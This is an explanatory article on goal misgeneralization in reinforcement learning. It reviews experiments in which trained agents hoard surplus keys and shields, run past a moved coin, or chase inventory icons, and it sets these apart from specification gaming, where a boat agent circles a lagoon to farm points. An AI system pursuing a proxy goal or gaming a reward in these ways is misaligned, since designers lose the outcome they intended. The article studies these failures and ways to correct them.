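# Over-collection of keys and coins in goal misgeneralization experiments

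## Reinforcement learning, useful items and learned goals

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment and learns to collect reward, a number it receives when certain events specified by the designer happen. Sometimes an agent that did well in training stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

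Some of the clearest laboratory cases of goal misgeneralization come from simple games in which an agent collects items. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a maze where only opening a chest earned reward and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. In the paper's better-known experiment, which used the side-scrolling platform game CoinRun, an agent rewarded only for reaching a coin ran past the coin after the researchers moved it.

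These two results are nearly opposites. In one, the agent collects too many keys, which are a means to reward but give none themselves, while in the other it ignores the coin, which is the rewarded object. An agent can't over-collect coins in CoinRun as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it, because each level has a single coin and ends when the agent collects it.

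### A maze with one key and one chest

In a simple example of reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a grid maze that contains one key and one locked chest. At each step, the agent receives an observation (a picture of the maze) and moves one square. It picks up the key by stepping onto it. If it steps onto the chest while holding the key, the chest opens, the key is used up, and the agent receives a reward of 1. Nothing else gives a reward. Opening the chest also ends the episode, which is one complete play of the game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the agent receives more reward.

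More precisely, training tries to raise the return, a sum in which later rewards weigh less. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it in this form:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is the discount factor, usually a number just below 1. If the shortest route to the chest by way of the key takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, the chest's reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, at the start. If the agent first fetches an unneeded second key from a far corner, adding twenty steps, that value falls to about 0.74. In a game with no other penalty for wasting time, only discounting makes the detour worse than the direct route. The size of the difference depends heavily on γ. Langosco and colleagues used 0.999, and at that setting the same detour only lowers the value from about 0.99 to 0.97.

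The agents have two trained parts: an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates the discounted reward still to come from the current position. Training uses these estimates to work out which of the actor's moves were better than expected. In the small maze, with γ at 0.99, an accurate critic would output about 0.90 at the start and 0.99 when the agent is one step from the chest with the key in hand. The actor and critic often share the lower layers of one network, but they have separate outputs and can learn different things. Only the actor moves the agent, so a high estimate from the critic is not enough on its own to predict what the agent will do.

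An agent trained on a single maze could memorize the moves. To prevent this, designers use procedurally generated levels, where a program creates a new layout and new object positions each time. The key and coin experiments use modified games from Procgen, a suite of sixteen procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. In most of the games, these agents became competent over the first several levels, but tests on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general. With varied training, performance on unfamiliar levels caught up with performance on familiar ones, though in some games this took as many as 10,000 training levels.

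That kind of test draws its unfamiliar levels from the same generator as the training levels, so both have the same distribution. Experiments on goal misgeneralization change the generator, which causes a distribution shift. Training on more levels from the original generator does not prepare an agent for this shift. For example, if chests outnumber keys in all 100,000 training mazes, the agent never loses reward by treating every key as worth fetching.

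### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective. The behavioral objective is the reward the agent appears to be optimizing in the new environment. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but pursues a behavioral objective that differs from the intended one.

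"Appears to be optimizing" is vague, and they make it exact by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the recorded sequence of states and actions:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · w(R), summed over possible reward functions R

D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · w(d), summed over "devices" d, meaning fixed rules that optimize nothing

The weights w express how plausible each reward function or device is beforehand. If the test reward is low and A(τ) is on average larger than D(τ), the policy is misgeneralizing and not merely broken. The researchers checked this on constructed trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that headed reliably for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it happened upon a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers judged from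 behavior for the mazes and CoinRun.

The same formula assigns a probability to each candidate R given what the agent did, and several candidates may fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues consider a plausible proxy enough for their purposes and allow that other objectives might explain the same behavior. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that goal misgeneralization happens, but it leaves open what exactly the agent is pursuing.

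A proxy goal leads to much the same behavior as the intended goal in training but to different behavior elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to classify levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true return by more than a chosen margin. The risk arises when an agent moves from a training distribution with hardly any distinguishing levels to a deployment distribution full of them.

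In the small maze, an agent that pursued only keys would have no reason to visit the chest, and training would correct it. A proxy that survives training must also value opening chests, for example by valuing each key and each opened chest at 1. With one key and one chest, the best route under that proxy is also the best route under the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. With the second key in the far corner, the best route under the proxy takes thirty steps and has a true return of 0.74 instead of 0.90, so the level is distinguishing for any margin smaller than the shortfall of about 0.16.

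Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. A key-gatherer that could no longer open chests would not qualify. They use "goal" to describe behavior, and say that a system can have one without any internal representation of it or "desire" to pursue it.

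### Incompetence and badly written rewards

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization, rather than plain incompetence, only if the agent remains capable. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a particular order and that learned in training to follow an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues' conference slides use a change in image contrast as the example of such a failure. When Shah and colleagues instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent got around obstacles as well as before but followed the partner into one penalty after another. This is goal misgeneralization, and the agent did worse than if it had stood still.

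A badly written reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The agent did what the reward encouraged, so the mistake was in the reward and not in how the agent generalized. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behavior like this, which satisfies the literal specification without achieving the outcome the designer intended.

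An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on the reward as written, while a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on it. If a designer gave a small reward for each key to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, then an agent that hoarded keys would be exploiting a misspecified reward, as the boat did. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, keys earned no reward, so the hoarding needs another explanation.

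### Surplus keys and detours

An instrumental item is an object that earns no reward itself, but the agent needs it to get a reward. A surplus item is an instrumental item beyond the number that can still lead to reward. In a maze with three keys and one chest, any key would open the chest, so no particular key is surplus at first. Once the agent holds one key, the other two are surplus. Over-collection is when an agent goes out of its way to gather surplus items.

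The phrase "going out of the way" matters because an agent in these games picks up a key just by touching it. Suppose the agent already holds one key, the chest lies six steps down a corridor, and a second key lies halfway along. An agent that pursues only chests and one that also pursues keys would both walk the six steps and pick up the extra key, so this path isn't evidence for either objective over the other. If the second key is instead at the end of a side passage five squares deep, the direct walk to the chest still takes six steps, but fetching the key first takes sixteen. An agent that makes that trip gives up discounted reward for a key it cannot use, which is hard to explain if it pursues only chests. A raw count of keys collected mixes the two situations and can overstate how strongly an agent pursues keys.

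Even a detour can result from poor navigation, so one trip up a side passage is weak evidence that an agent is seeking keys. Experimenters need a baseline to tell whether trips end at keys more often than they would if the agent moved aimlessly. Shah and colleagues compared how fast their agents picked up shields in another grid game with the rate for an agent moving at random. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible.

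### Four levels of attachment

Even if the detours are real and directed at keys, it is still unclear whether the agent pursues keys as such. It could be pursuing an appearance (a patch of pixels in the color of a key), an item type (a key, however the game draws it), a functional role (whatever opens chests), or a general resource (whatever widens its later options, of which keys would be one instance).

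In training, these descriptions apply to the same objects. Only keys have the key color, only keys open chests, and opening chests is the only thing in the game worth being equipped for. The reward therefore doesn't favor one description over another. Counting the keys an agent gathers in a maze full of ordinary keys can't show which one it learned, but testing it with a new kind of item can. The table shows whether an agent would go out of its way for each of four invented items, assuming its pursuit has exactly one level of attachment and it can recognize what the item does.

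| New item | Appearance | Item type | Functional role | General resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-colored gem that opens nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Key in an unfamiliar color | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crowbar that opens chests | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Battery that opens nothing but allows extra moves | No | No | No | Yes |

Real agents may not be this tidy, since "appearance" alone covers several features that can vary separately. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, then had them choose between objects that combined these features differently. Such choices can show which visible features attract an agent, but they have no bearing on functional roles because the objects in those mazes are not tools for anything.

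The assumption that an agent can recognize what an item does is also demanding. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues have no memory between steps, so seeing a crowbar open one chest would not teach them to look for another crowbar. Such an agent might ignore the crowbar only because it had no way to learn what crowbars are for.

Over-collection is also harder to explain than it may seem at the two more general levels, where the agent pursues things that open chests or things that widen its options. A surplus key opens no more chests and adds no options in its maze, so an agent that accurately tracked either would leave it there. To account for the detours, the agent would have to pursue things that *usually* opened chests or widened options in training, and keep pursuing them in a maze where they no longer do.

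## The 2022 keys-and-chests experiment

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game that could show an agent learning the wrong goal. It works like the one-key maze described earlier, except that there are several keys and chests and play continues after the agent opens a chest. Any key opens any chest, each chest opens only once, and the agent can carry any number of keys. An agent without a key can walk across a chest, but nothing happens.

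Barnett proposed training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. The agent would hardly ever need to look for a chest, because it would nearly always run into one on its way to the next key. Trying to collect as many keys as possible would therefore work about as well as trying to open chests. He also suggested keeping training episodes short, so that the agent would almost never run out of keys to look for. The test mazes would have many keys and few chests. Barnett expected that an agent that had learned to collect keys would spend all its time on them and earn nothing. He compared this to people's craving for calories, which helped when food was scarce and can do harm now that it is plentiful.

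Barnett wanted to rule out incompetence by testing the agent in a maze much larger than any it had trained in and seeing whether it navigated easily and collected many keys but opened few or no chests. He also suggested writing two policies by hand, one best at collecting keys and the other best at opening chests, and checking which the trained agent resembled more.

### Doubts about how much the agent should see

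One commenter on the proposal thought the result would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. If it could see the whole maze, it could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. That policy would still earn full reward when keys became plentiful, so no failure would appear.

The commenter expected the demonstration to work better if the agent saw only the 5-by-5 squares around it. The agent would then have to explore, and it would learn to pick up any key it saw and to open any chest it saw while carrying a key. This habit would not reduce its reward in training as long as it always passed a chest before it reached a second key. In the test mazes, the agent would keep picking up the keys around it and would not look for chests, though it would probably still open one it came across. With such a narrow view, the agent would also need memory to keep track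 of where it had been. The commenter thought both versions were worth running.

Barnett had presented the game as a way to study mesa-optimization, in which a trained system itself searches for actions that serve some objective. A commenter questioned whether key collecting would be enough evidence of this if the agent's policy was very simple. Someone else replied that internal search did not matter, because the risk comes from capabilities that carry over to a new situation when the objective does not.

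### How the researchers built and trained the agent

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) turned Barnett's proposal into an experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the paper published in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the behavioral view and did not claim that their agent searched internally.

The 2022 experiment applied Barnett's rules to Heist, a Procgen maze game in which the player normally collects colored keys to get past locks and steal a gem. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

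The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through many updates and limits how much each one can change it. Their default for all experiments was 200 million steps across 100,000 generated levels, or about 2,000 steps per level. A training run took roughly 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The actor and the critic shared a convolutional network, which scans an image for the same small patterns wherever they occur.

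The agent had no memory because its network had no recurrent layers and received no earlier frames. Its only information about the keys it had picked up came from the game's inventory display, which shows the agent's keys in the top right corner of the picture.

The researchers used Procgen's "hard" setting and not one of the suite's variants that test memory, so the agent most likely saw the whole maze at every step. If so, the failure appeared in the version where the commenter had thought it less likely.

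### What the agent did with the extra keys

In the mazes with many keys, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Suppose a maze has eight keys and four chests (invented numbers, since the paper gives only the ratio). Once the agent has opened three chests and is carrying a fourth key, it needs only to walk to the last chest, but it first collects the keys still on the floor.

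This is a milder failure than the one Barnett had predicted. The agent did open chests, so its goal can't have been keys alone.

Occasionally, however, the agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in its inventory display.

The evidence for these descriptions is videos and a graph of average return during training. In the graph, return is much lower in the mazes with many keys than in the training mazes. The researchers do not report how many surplus keys the agent collected or in what share of episodes it went after the icons. They also did not run Barnett's comparison with two hand-written policies. In their CoinRun experiment, they did count how often agents died or got stuck and how often agents reached the end of the level without the coin.

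The videos are stronger evidence of over-collection than the graph. A viewer can see the agent turn away from a chest, walk down a side passage and come back with a key it doesn't need. Average return doesn't record the agent's route. But a few videos can't show how often the agent takes such detours or how long they are. The researchers also describe only one agent, and another training run might produce a weaker or stronger habit.

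### Fewer chests or worse behavior?

It is tempting to read the gap between the two returns as the cost of collecting surplus keys. But the return also depends on how many chests the agent is able to open in each maze, and that number is the smaller of the two counts:

most chests the agent can open = min(keys, chests)

In training, the keys run out first, so the agent can open only as many chests as there are keys. In the test mazes, it has enough keys to open every chest. Reversing the ratio of keys to chests from 1:2 to 2:1 may or may not change the maximum number of chests it can open. The table shows three ways to reverse the ratio, all starting from an invented training maze with four keys and eight chests.

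| How the designer reverses the ratio | Test maze | Limit in training | Limit at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two numbers | 8 keys, 4 chests | 4 | 4 |
| Keep the keys and remove chests | 4 keys, 2 chests | 4 | 2 |
| Keep the chests and add keys | 16 keys, 8 chests | 4 | 8 |

If the designer swaps the numbers of keys and chests, half of the chests disappear, but the most chests an agent can open stays the same because it never had enough keys for the others. None of the drop in return then comes from having fewer chests. If the designer removes chests and keeps the keys, even a perfect agent earns half as much as before. If the designer adds keys instead, a perfect agent could earn twice as much, so the drop in return understates how badly the trained agent did.

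If a training maze has k keys and a test maze has c chests, a perfect agent's total reward changes by a factor of c/k. The released environment code would show the values of c and k in this experiment. In their later version of the game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests to mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either.

If the limit was also the same in the original experiment, the detours alone would be a poor explanation for a much lower return. A chest gives the same reward whenever the agent opens it, so if the graph shows total reward without discounting, an agent that fetched every surplus key and then opened every chest would score as well as a perfect one. Discounting would change this only slightly. At the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour reduces the value of later chests by about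 10 percent, and it would take a detour of almost 700 steps to halve their value.

A large drop would therefore mean that the agent left many chests closed. Chasing the icons could explain part of this, but probably only a small part if the agent rarely did it. If the agent left one of four chests closed in one episode out of ten, the average total reward would fall by only 2.5 percent. The agent may also have run out of time, or it may have been worse at navigating mazes crowded with keys. The latter would be a loss of capability, not a wrong goal.

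### Three descriptions of the same behavior

Koch and colleagues describe the agent's objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests." They base this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, according to which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. By this standard, the word "sometimes" weakens the description, because it helps predict that the agent will go after keys but not when it will visit a chest.

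The researchers also presented the experiment in an online post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021). A commenter, adamShimi, suggested a slightly different objective, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests." He asked whether the agent went on to open all the chests in the episodes where it didn't get stuck on its inventory. Nobody answered his question under the post.

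An agent can follow adamShimi's rule without a memory, by heading for a key whenever the picture shows one on the floor and for a chest otherwise. The rule allows some chests to be opened early, since the agent opens a chest by walking onto it with a key, but it excludes detours to a chest while there are still keys on the floor. Suppose an agent carrying a key reaches a junction, with a chest two steps away in a dead end and the next key ten steps away in the other direction. Under adamShimi's rule, the agent always goes for the key first, whereas under the researchers' description it might go to the chest first.

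This difference affects whether the result is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. The researchers' definition requires the agent to earn low reward in the new environment. An agent that collected every key and then reliably opened every chest would lose only a little discounted reward. One could then say that it still pursued chests and merely collected far too many keys first. The much lower return at test is evidence against this interpretation, but only if the number of chests the agent could open did not also fall.

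A third possibility is that the agent goes to the nearest key in view and opens any chests on the way, with no plan for collecting as many keys as possible. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with one key four steps to its right and three keys five, six and seven steps to its left. An agent that planned routes to collect many keys quickly would go left, because after seven steps it would have three keys instead of one. An agent that always went to the nearest key would go right. The researchers do not describe the order in which their agent collected keys, so their results fit either kind of agent.

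The nearest-key rule alone, however, does not explain what the agent does after it has collected every key on the floor. The only keys left in the picture are then the icons in the corner. If the agent took these icons for keys, it would go after them in every episode in which it had keys left over, but the researchers saw this only occasionally. If it could tell the icons from real keys, it would have no target and would open the remaining chests only by accident. To fit the reports, the rule needs an addition such as "and if there are no keys left, go to a chest." It then predicts the same overall sequence as adamShimi's rule and differs only in the route from key to key.

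adamShimi's description therefore fits the reported behavior at least as well as the researchers' own, and it makes more definite predictions. The exception is the episodes with the icons, which neither description predicts. Barnett's comparison would have helped to rule out an agent that pursued only chests, but it would not have decided between these descriptions. A policy that is best at collecting keys has nothing left to do after the last key, and that is exactly when the trained agent's behavior would be most informative. The comparison would need another hand-written policy that collects all the keys and then opens all the chests.

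### Why the inventory icons matter

The icons are this experiment's best evidence of what about keys attracts the agent. An icon looks like a key, but the agent can't pick it up and gains nothing by moving toward it. An agent that recognizes items correctly would therefore pursue an icon only if the appearance of keys attracted it. The same is true of the key-colored gem that opens nothing.

The network's design makes such a confusion plausible. If the game draws the icons in the corner like the keys on the floor, the early layers of a convolutional network will respond to both in much the same way. The later layers then have to learn that the agent should fetch a key on the floor, while a key in the corner means that it can open a chest.

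The test mazes may also have made this distinction harder. The display can never show more keys than the maze contained at the start. If the training mazes had four keys and the test mazes had eight, the agent could see five or more icons in the corner, which never happened in training.

The agent kept trying for the rest of the episode, but it had no memory of its failed attempts. Whenever it saw the same picture again, it chose among its actions with the same probabilities as before. Even a weak attraction could therefore keep it in the corner for a long time, so its persistence doesn't show that the attraction was strong.

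The agent may also have been stuck for reasons unrelated to the icons. In another experiment by Koch and colleagues, with colored gems and stars but no keys, the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner too. Videos of an agent pushing toward the top right of the maze would look much the same in either case.

Even if the agent was trying to reach the icons, it may have mistaken them for real keys. An agent that pursues whatever opens chests still has to recognize keys by how they look, so it could make this mistake. The mistake would show which visual features the agent uses to recognize keys, but not whether it pursues keys for their looks or for what they do.

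If the agent went after the icons in one episode out of fifty, it collected its keys in the other forty-nine without doing so, and must usually have been able to tell the icons apart from keys on the floor. If it went after them in half of all episodes with leftover keys, it would be much more credible that the agent was attracted to the look of a key.

An experimenter could also move the inventory display to a different corner or replace the icons with a number. If the agent followed the icons to the new corner, the icons must be attracting it. If it still ended up in the top right, the cause would more likely be that part of the maze.

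## Later experiments with surplus keys and shields

The agent in the 2022 experiment never saw a maze with spare keys until its test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game to find out how many such mazes an agent has to practice on before it stops hoarding keys, and whether choosing the practice mazes more carefully could lower that number.

### The rebuilt game

The levels are 13-by-13 grids in which each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. A key-poor level has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a key-rich level has 10 keys and 3 chests. The reward is again 1 for each opened chest. The episode ends after 128 steps or when three chests have been opened, which is the most that can be opened in either kind of level.

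The agent sees the whole level as a stack of five grids, which mark the walls, the agent, the unopened chests, the keys on the floor and the keys in the inventory. Because the inventory keys have their own grid, the agent is much less likely to chase them in the way the 2022 agent chased its inventory icons.

The researchers decided in advance what goal an agent would pursue if it misgeneralized. This proxy goal rewards keys as well as chests, for example with η for each chest and 1 − η for each key, where η is between 0 and 1. They never trained an agent on this reward and used it only to work out which levels are distinguishing.

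In a key-poor level, the proxy may lead an agent to fetch keys slightly too early, but the agent still goes on to the chests. In a key-rich level, the rule that ends the episode makes the two goals favor different actions. Suppose an agent has opened two chests and is standing beside the third with a key, while five keys remain on the floor. With η at 0.5, opening the chest earns 0.5 and ends the episode, but collecting the five keys first would earn another 2.5. The best policy under the proxy therefore collects the keys first, while the best policy under the true goal opens the chest at once.

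This can happen even if the proxy gives keys little value. If η is 0.99, a key is worth only 0.01. If collecting the five keys takes 40 steps, the delay lowers the value of the chest by about 0.04, but the keys add about 0.05. So an agent that collects all the remaining keys before opening the last chest may value keys a great deal or hardly at all.

The researchers classified levels only by the number of keys and chests, which is approximate. An agent that pursues only chests will sometimes pick up two keys in a row, if the second is close by and picking it up now saves a walk later. In some key-rich levels, all the keys may lie on the shortest route through the chests, so both goals lead to the same path.

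### How many key-rich levels ordinary training needed

The researchers' baseline was domain randomization, a standard method that draws new random levels from a fixed mix throughout training. They varied the share of key-rich levels in the mix from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and also trained some agents with no key-rich levels and others with only key-rich levels. Each agent trained for 400 million steps with PPO, the algorithm used in the 2022 experiment, and again had no memory. The researchers then tested the agents on 256 key-rich levels. The results are averages over several training runs, whereas the 2022 paper describes a single agent.

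Agents trained this way misgeneralized unless at least about 10 percent of their training levels were key-rich. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels had been enough to prevent the failure.

Each round of training ran 256 copies of the game for 128 steps. If every copy received a new level each round, an agent saw about 3.1 million levels in total. Even at a share of 1 percent, about 31,000 of those were key-rich. These levels gave the agent many chances to learn that spare keys are worthless, but they made up too little of its training to change its behavior, and it still went wrong in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that ordinary training allows this kind of failure when distinguishing levels are rare enough.

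### Hoarding or poor navigation?

A low score in a key-rich level could mean that the agent spent its time on keys or that it was bad at reaching chests. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers tested the agents in key-poor levels, where all of them did well except those trained only on key-rich levels. They also recorded how many keys the agents carried, on average, during play in key-rich levels, and found that the training mixes that led to low scores also led to fuller inventories.

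As in the 2022 game, delay alone has little effect on the score. The discount factor is again 0.999 and episodes last at most 128 steps, so delay can lower a score by at most 12 percent, and any larger shortfall must come from unopened chests.

The inventory count, however, includes keys that the agent picked up in passing. In a key-rich level, about one open square in thirteen has a key on it, so even an agent that only wandered looking for chests would soon gather several. It would also keep them longer than an agent that found the chests quickly. Poor navigation could therefore produce both a low score and a full inventory.

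The good scores in key-poor levels only partly rule this out. An agent that does well there can navigate, because it must cross a maze to reach one of three keys. But it rarely has to cross a maze to reach a chest, because there are ten. It could have learned to find distant keys without learning to find distant chests. To test this, the researchers could have given the agent three keys at the start, put no keys on the floor, and placed three chests far away. If the agent went straight to the chests, its low scores in ordinary key-rich levels would have to come from the keys.

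Hoarding still seems more likely to be the main cause. The agents that scored badly were capable in the levels they knew, and Langosco and colleagues had filmed their agent making detours for keys in a very similar game. But the 2025 results don't show how much of the lost reward was due to detours and how much to the agent being slow to find chests.

### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

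The researchers' remedy was to have the agent practice where its *regret* is highest. Regret is the difference between the best score anyone could get in a level and the score the agent gets:

G(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V(π, θ) is the agent's expected return in that level, and V*(θ) is the highest expected return of any policy.

Suppose the best route through a key-rich level opens chests after 10, 20 and 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, that route's return is about 2.94. A hoarding agent collects keys first, opens one chest after 90 steps and another after 110, and runs out of time before reaching the third. Its return is about 1.81, so its regret is 1.13. In a key-poor level, the same agent might get 2.90 out of a possible 2.94, a regret of 0.04.

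If one training level in a thousand is key-rich, teaching the agent not to hoard keys raises its average return by about 0.001. Small improvements in the key-poor levels raise it far more, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the agent to stop hoarding. If a trainer detected the high regret in key-rich levels and made them half of the practice levels, the same change in behavior would raise the average by more than 0.5. Once the agent stopped hoarding, its regret in these levels would fall and the trainer would move on to others.

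In its ideal form, this method minimizes a policy's worst-case regret across levels, an objective called *minimax expected regret*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this prevents goal misgeneralization. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its expected return on any mix of levels is within ε of the best achievable.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including any it meets after training. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

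This method works without anyone knowing the proxy goal, which is an advantage because designers usually won't know it. But the guarantee holds only for levels the trainer can produce, and only if the reward is correct in those levels. It is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level, since there may be no single policy that plays every level perfectly. It also assumes that training gets close to the ideal policy, which the proof can't ensure.

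### How the regret-seeking trainers did

The researchers tried two existing methods that approximate the ideal. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels for practice. It regularly draws new levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels the agent practices on. In the main experiments, it applied twelve small edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving a key, but never changed the number of keys or chests. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a key-rich level but could not create one from a key-poor level.

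Both methods require the best possible score in a level, which the researchers computed exactly by trying every sensible order of collection. In a key-rich level, there are 720 ways to choose three of the ten keys in order, 6 orders for the three chests, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. That makes 21,600 sequences per level.

With these exact scores, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization at every positive share of key-rich levels, down to 0.001 percent. At that share, it would have drawn only about 30 key-rich levels from the mix during training, whereas ordinary training failed with a thousand times as many.

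When the mix contained no key-rich levels, ACCEL had none to copy. The researchers then tried a version whose edits could also reset the numbers of keys and chests, making keys or chests scarce with equal probability. This version filled its store with key-rich levels even though the mix had none. It could do so because its designers had already thought of making keys plentiful.

### Why estimating the best score failed

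Computing the best score exactly is possible in a small maze but not in most tasks people care about. The researchers therefore also tested an estimate, which is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck in a key-rich level, because the level has so few chests. The hoarding agent from the earlier example averages a return of 1.81 where 2.94 is possible, so its true regret is 1.13. If its best run so far returned 1.90, the trainer would estimate a regret of only 0.09. In a key-poor level with many chests, the agent might average 2.6 and have reached 2.9 once, for an estimated regret of 0.3. The trainer would then choose the key-poor level for practice, although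 the agent loses much more in the key-rich one.

The trainer can detect a mistake only if the agent has at some point avoided it. It therefore misses the reward an agent loses through a firmly established habit of hoarding. This problem probably affected ACCEL more than prioritized level replay because ACCEL also copies the levels it has wrongly chosen. The researchers suggest training a separate network to estimate how much reward a level allows, but they did not test this.

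The researchers also tried training agents on the levels where they scored lowest, which doesn't require knowing the best possible score. The resulting agents were incompetent even in key-poor levels. Selecting for low scores soon turns up levels where the agent earns nothing, for instance because walls block off every chest. The agent can't learn anything from such levels. Selecting for true regret would exclude them, because no policy could do better there and the regret is zero.

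### Only one kind of key

The researchers specified in advance a proxy goal about a type of item, and their experiments measure only how well an agent's behavior fits that goal. They did not compare it with goals at the other levels of attachment, and they could not have done so in this game, because every key is a marked square in the same grid and nothing else looks like a key or opens a chest.

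The success of regret-based training doesn't settle the matter either. The trainer penalizes any policy that loses reward in key-rich levels, so it would correct an agent attracted to marked squares in the key grid as well as one attracted to whatever usually opens chests. The guarantee also covers only the game, so it implies nothing about how a corrected agent would treat a crowbar.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

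Shah and colleagues had found a similar habit with shields in 2022. Their agent moves through a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision gives a reward of -1 unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields give no reward, but they are instrumental in a slightly wider sense than keys because they protect the agent from losses while it collects apples.

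The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterward. The researchers trained some agents in episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, so an agent that always preferred shields would do well. They then let these agents play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made any further shields surplus, but they kept collecting shields and got fewer apples as a result. Shah and colleagues describe "a high number of extra shields" on the project's web page.

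Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, as one would expect if they only picked them up in passing. Agents trained in 25-step episodes collected more. This comparison makes the shield experiment better evidence of deliberate collecting than the inventory counts in the keys-and-chests game. It uses eight training runs for each episode length, which remained after the researchers discarded the best and the worst of ten.

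The agents trained for 25 steps did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. Such an agent might have a mild preference for shields that never changes, or it might lose some of its interest in shields when the monsters disappear. In the second case, its pursuit of shields would depend at least partly on what they are for. The reported averages for groups of agents don't show which explanation is right.

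The shield experiment makes it less likely that over-collection is specific to keys, mazes or one training algorithm, since the researchers used a different algorithm, V-MPO. It also shows that items can become surplus without anyone adding more to the grid. Because the episode ran longer than in training, the agent's own actions removed the need for shields.

The shield experiment adds no evidence about the level of attachment, because all shields look alike and nothing else stops a monster. The researchers' description of the misgeneralized goal, "collect apples and shields," again names types of items. Keys and shields are both useful, but the two experiments together are not evidence of a general interest in resources, because the agents that hoarded one had never seen the other. To show such an interest, a single agent would have to be ready to collect useful items of a kind it had not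 learned to collect in training.

The two results also can't show how common over-collection is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and the keys-and-chests game has the same purpose.

### A language model and a useless key

A model can be drawn to useless keys without having been trained on scarce ones. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs.

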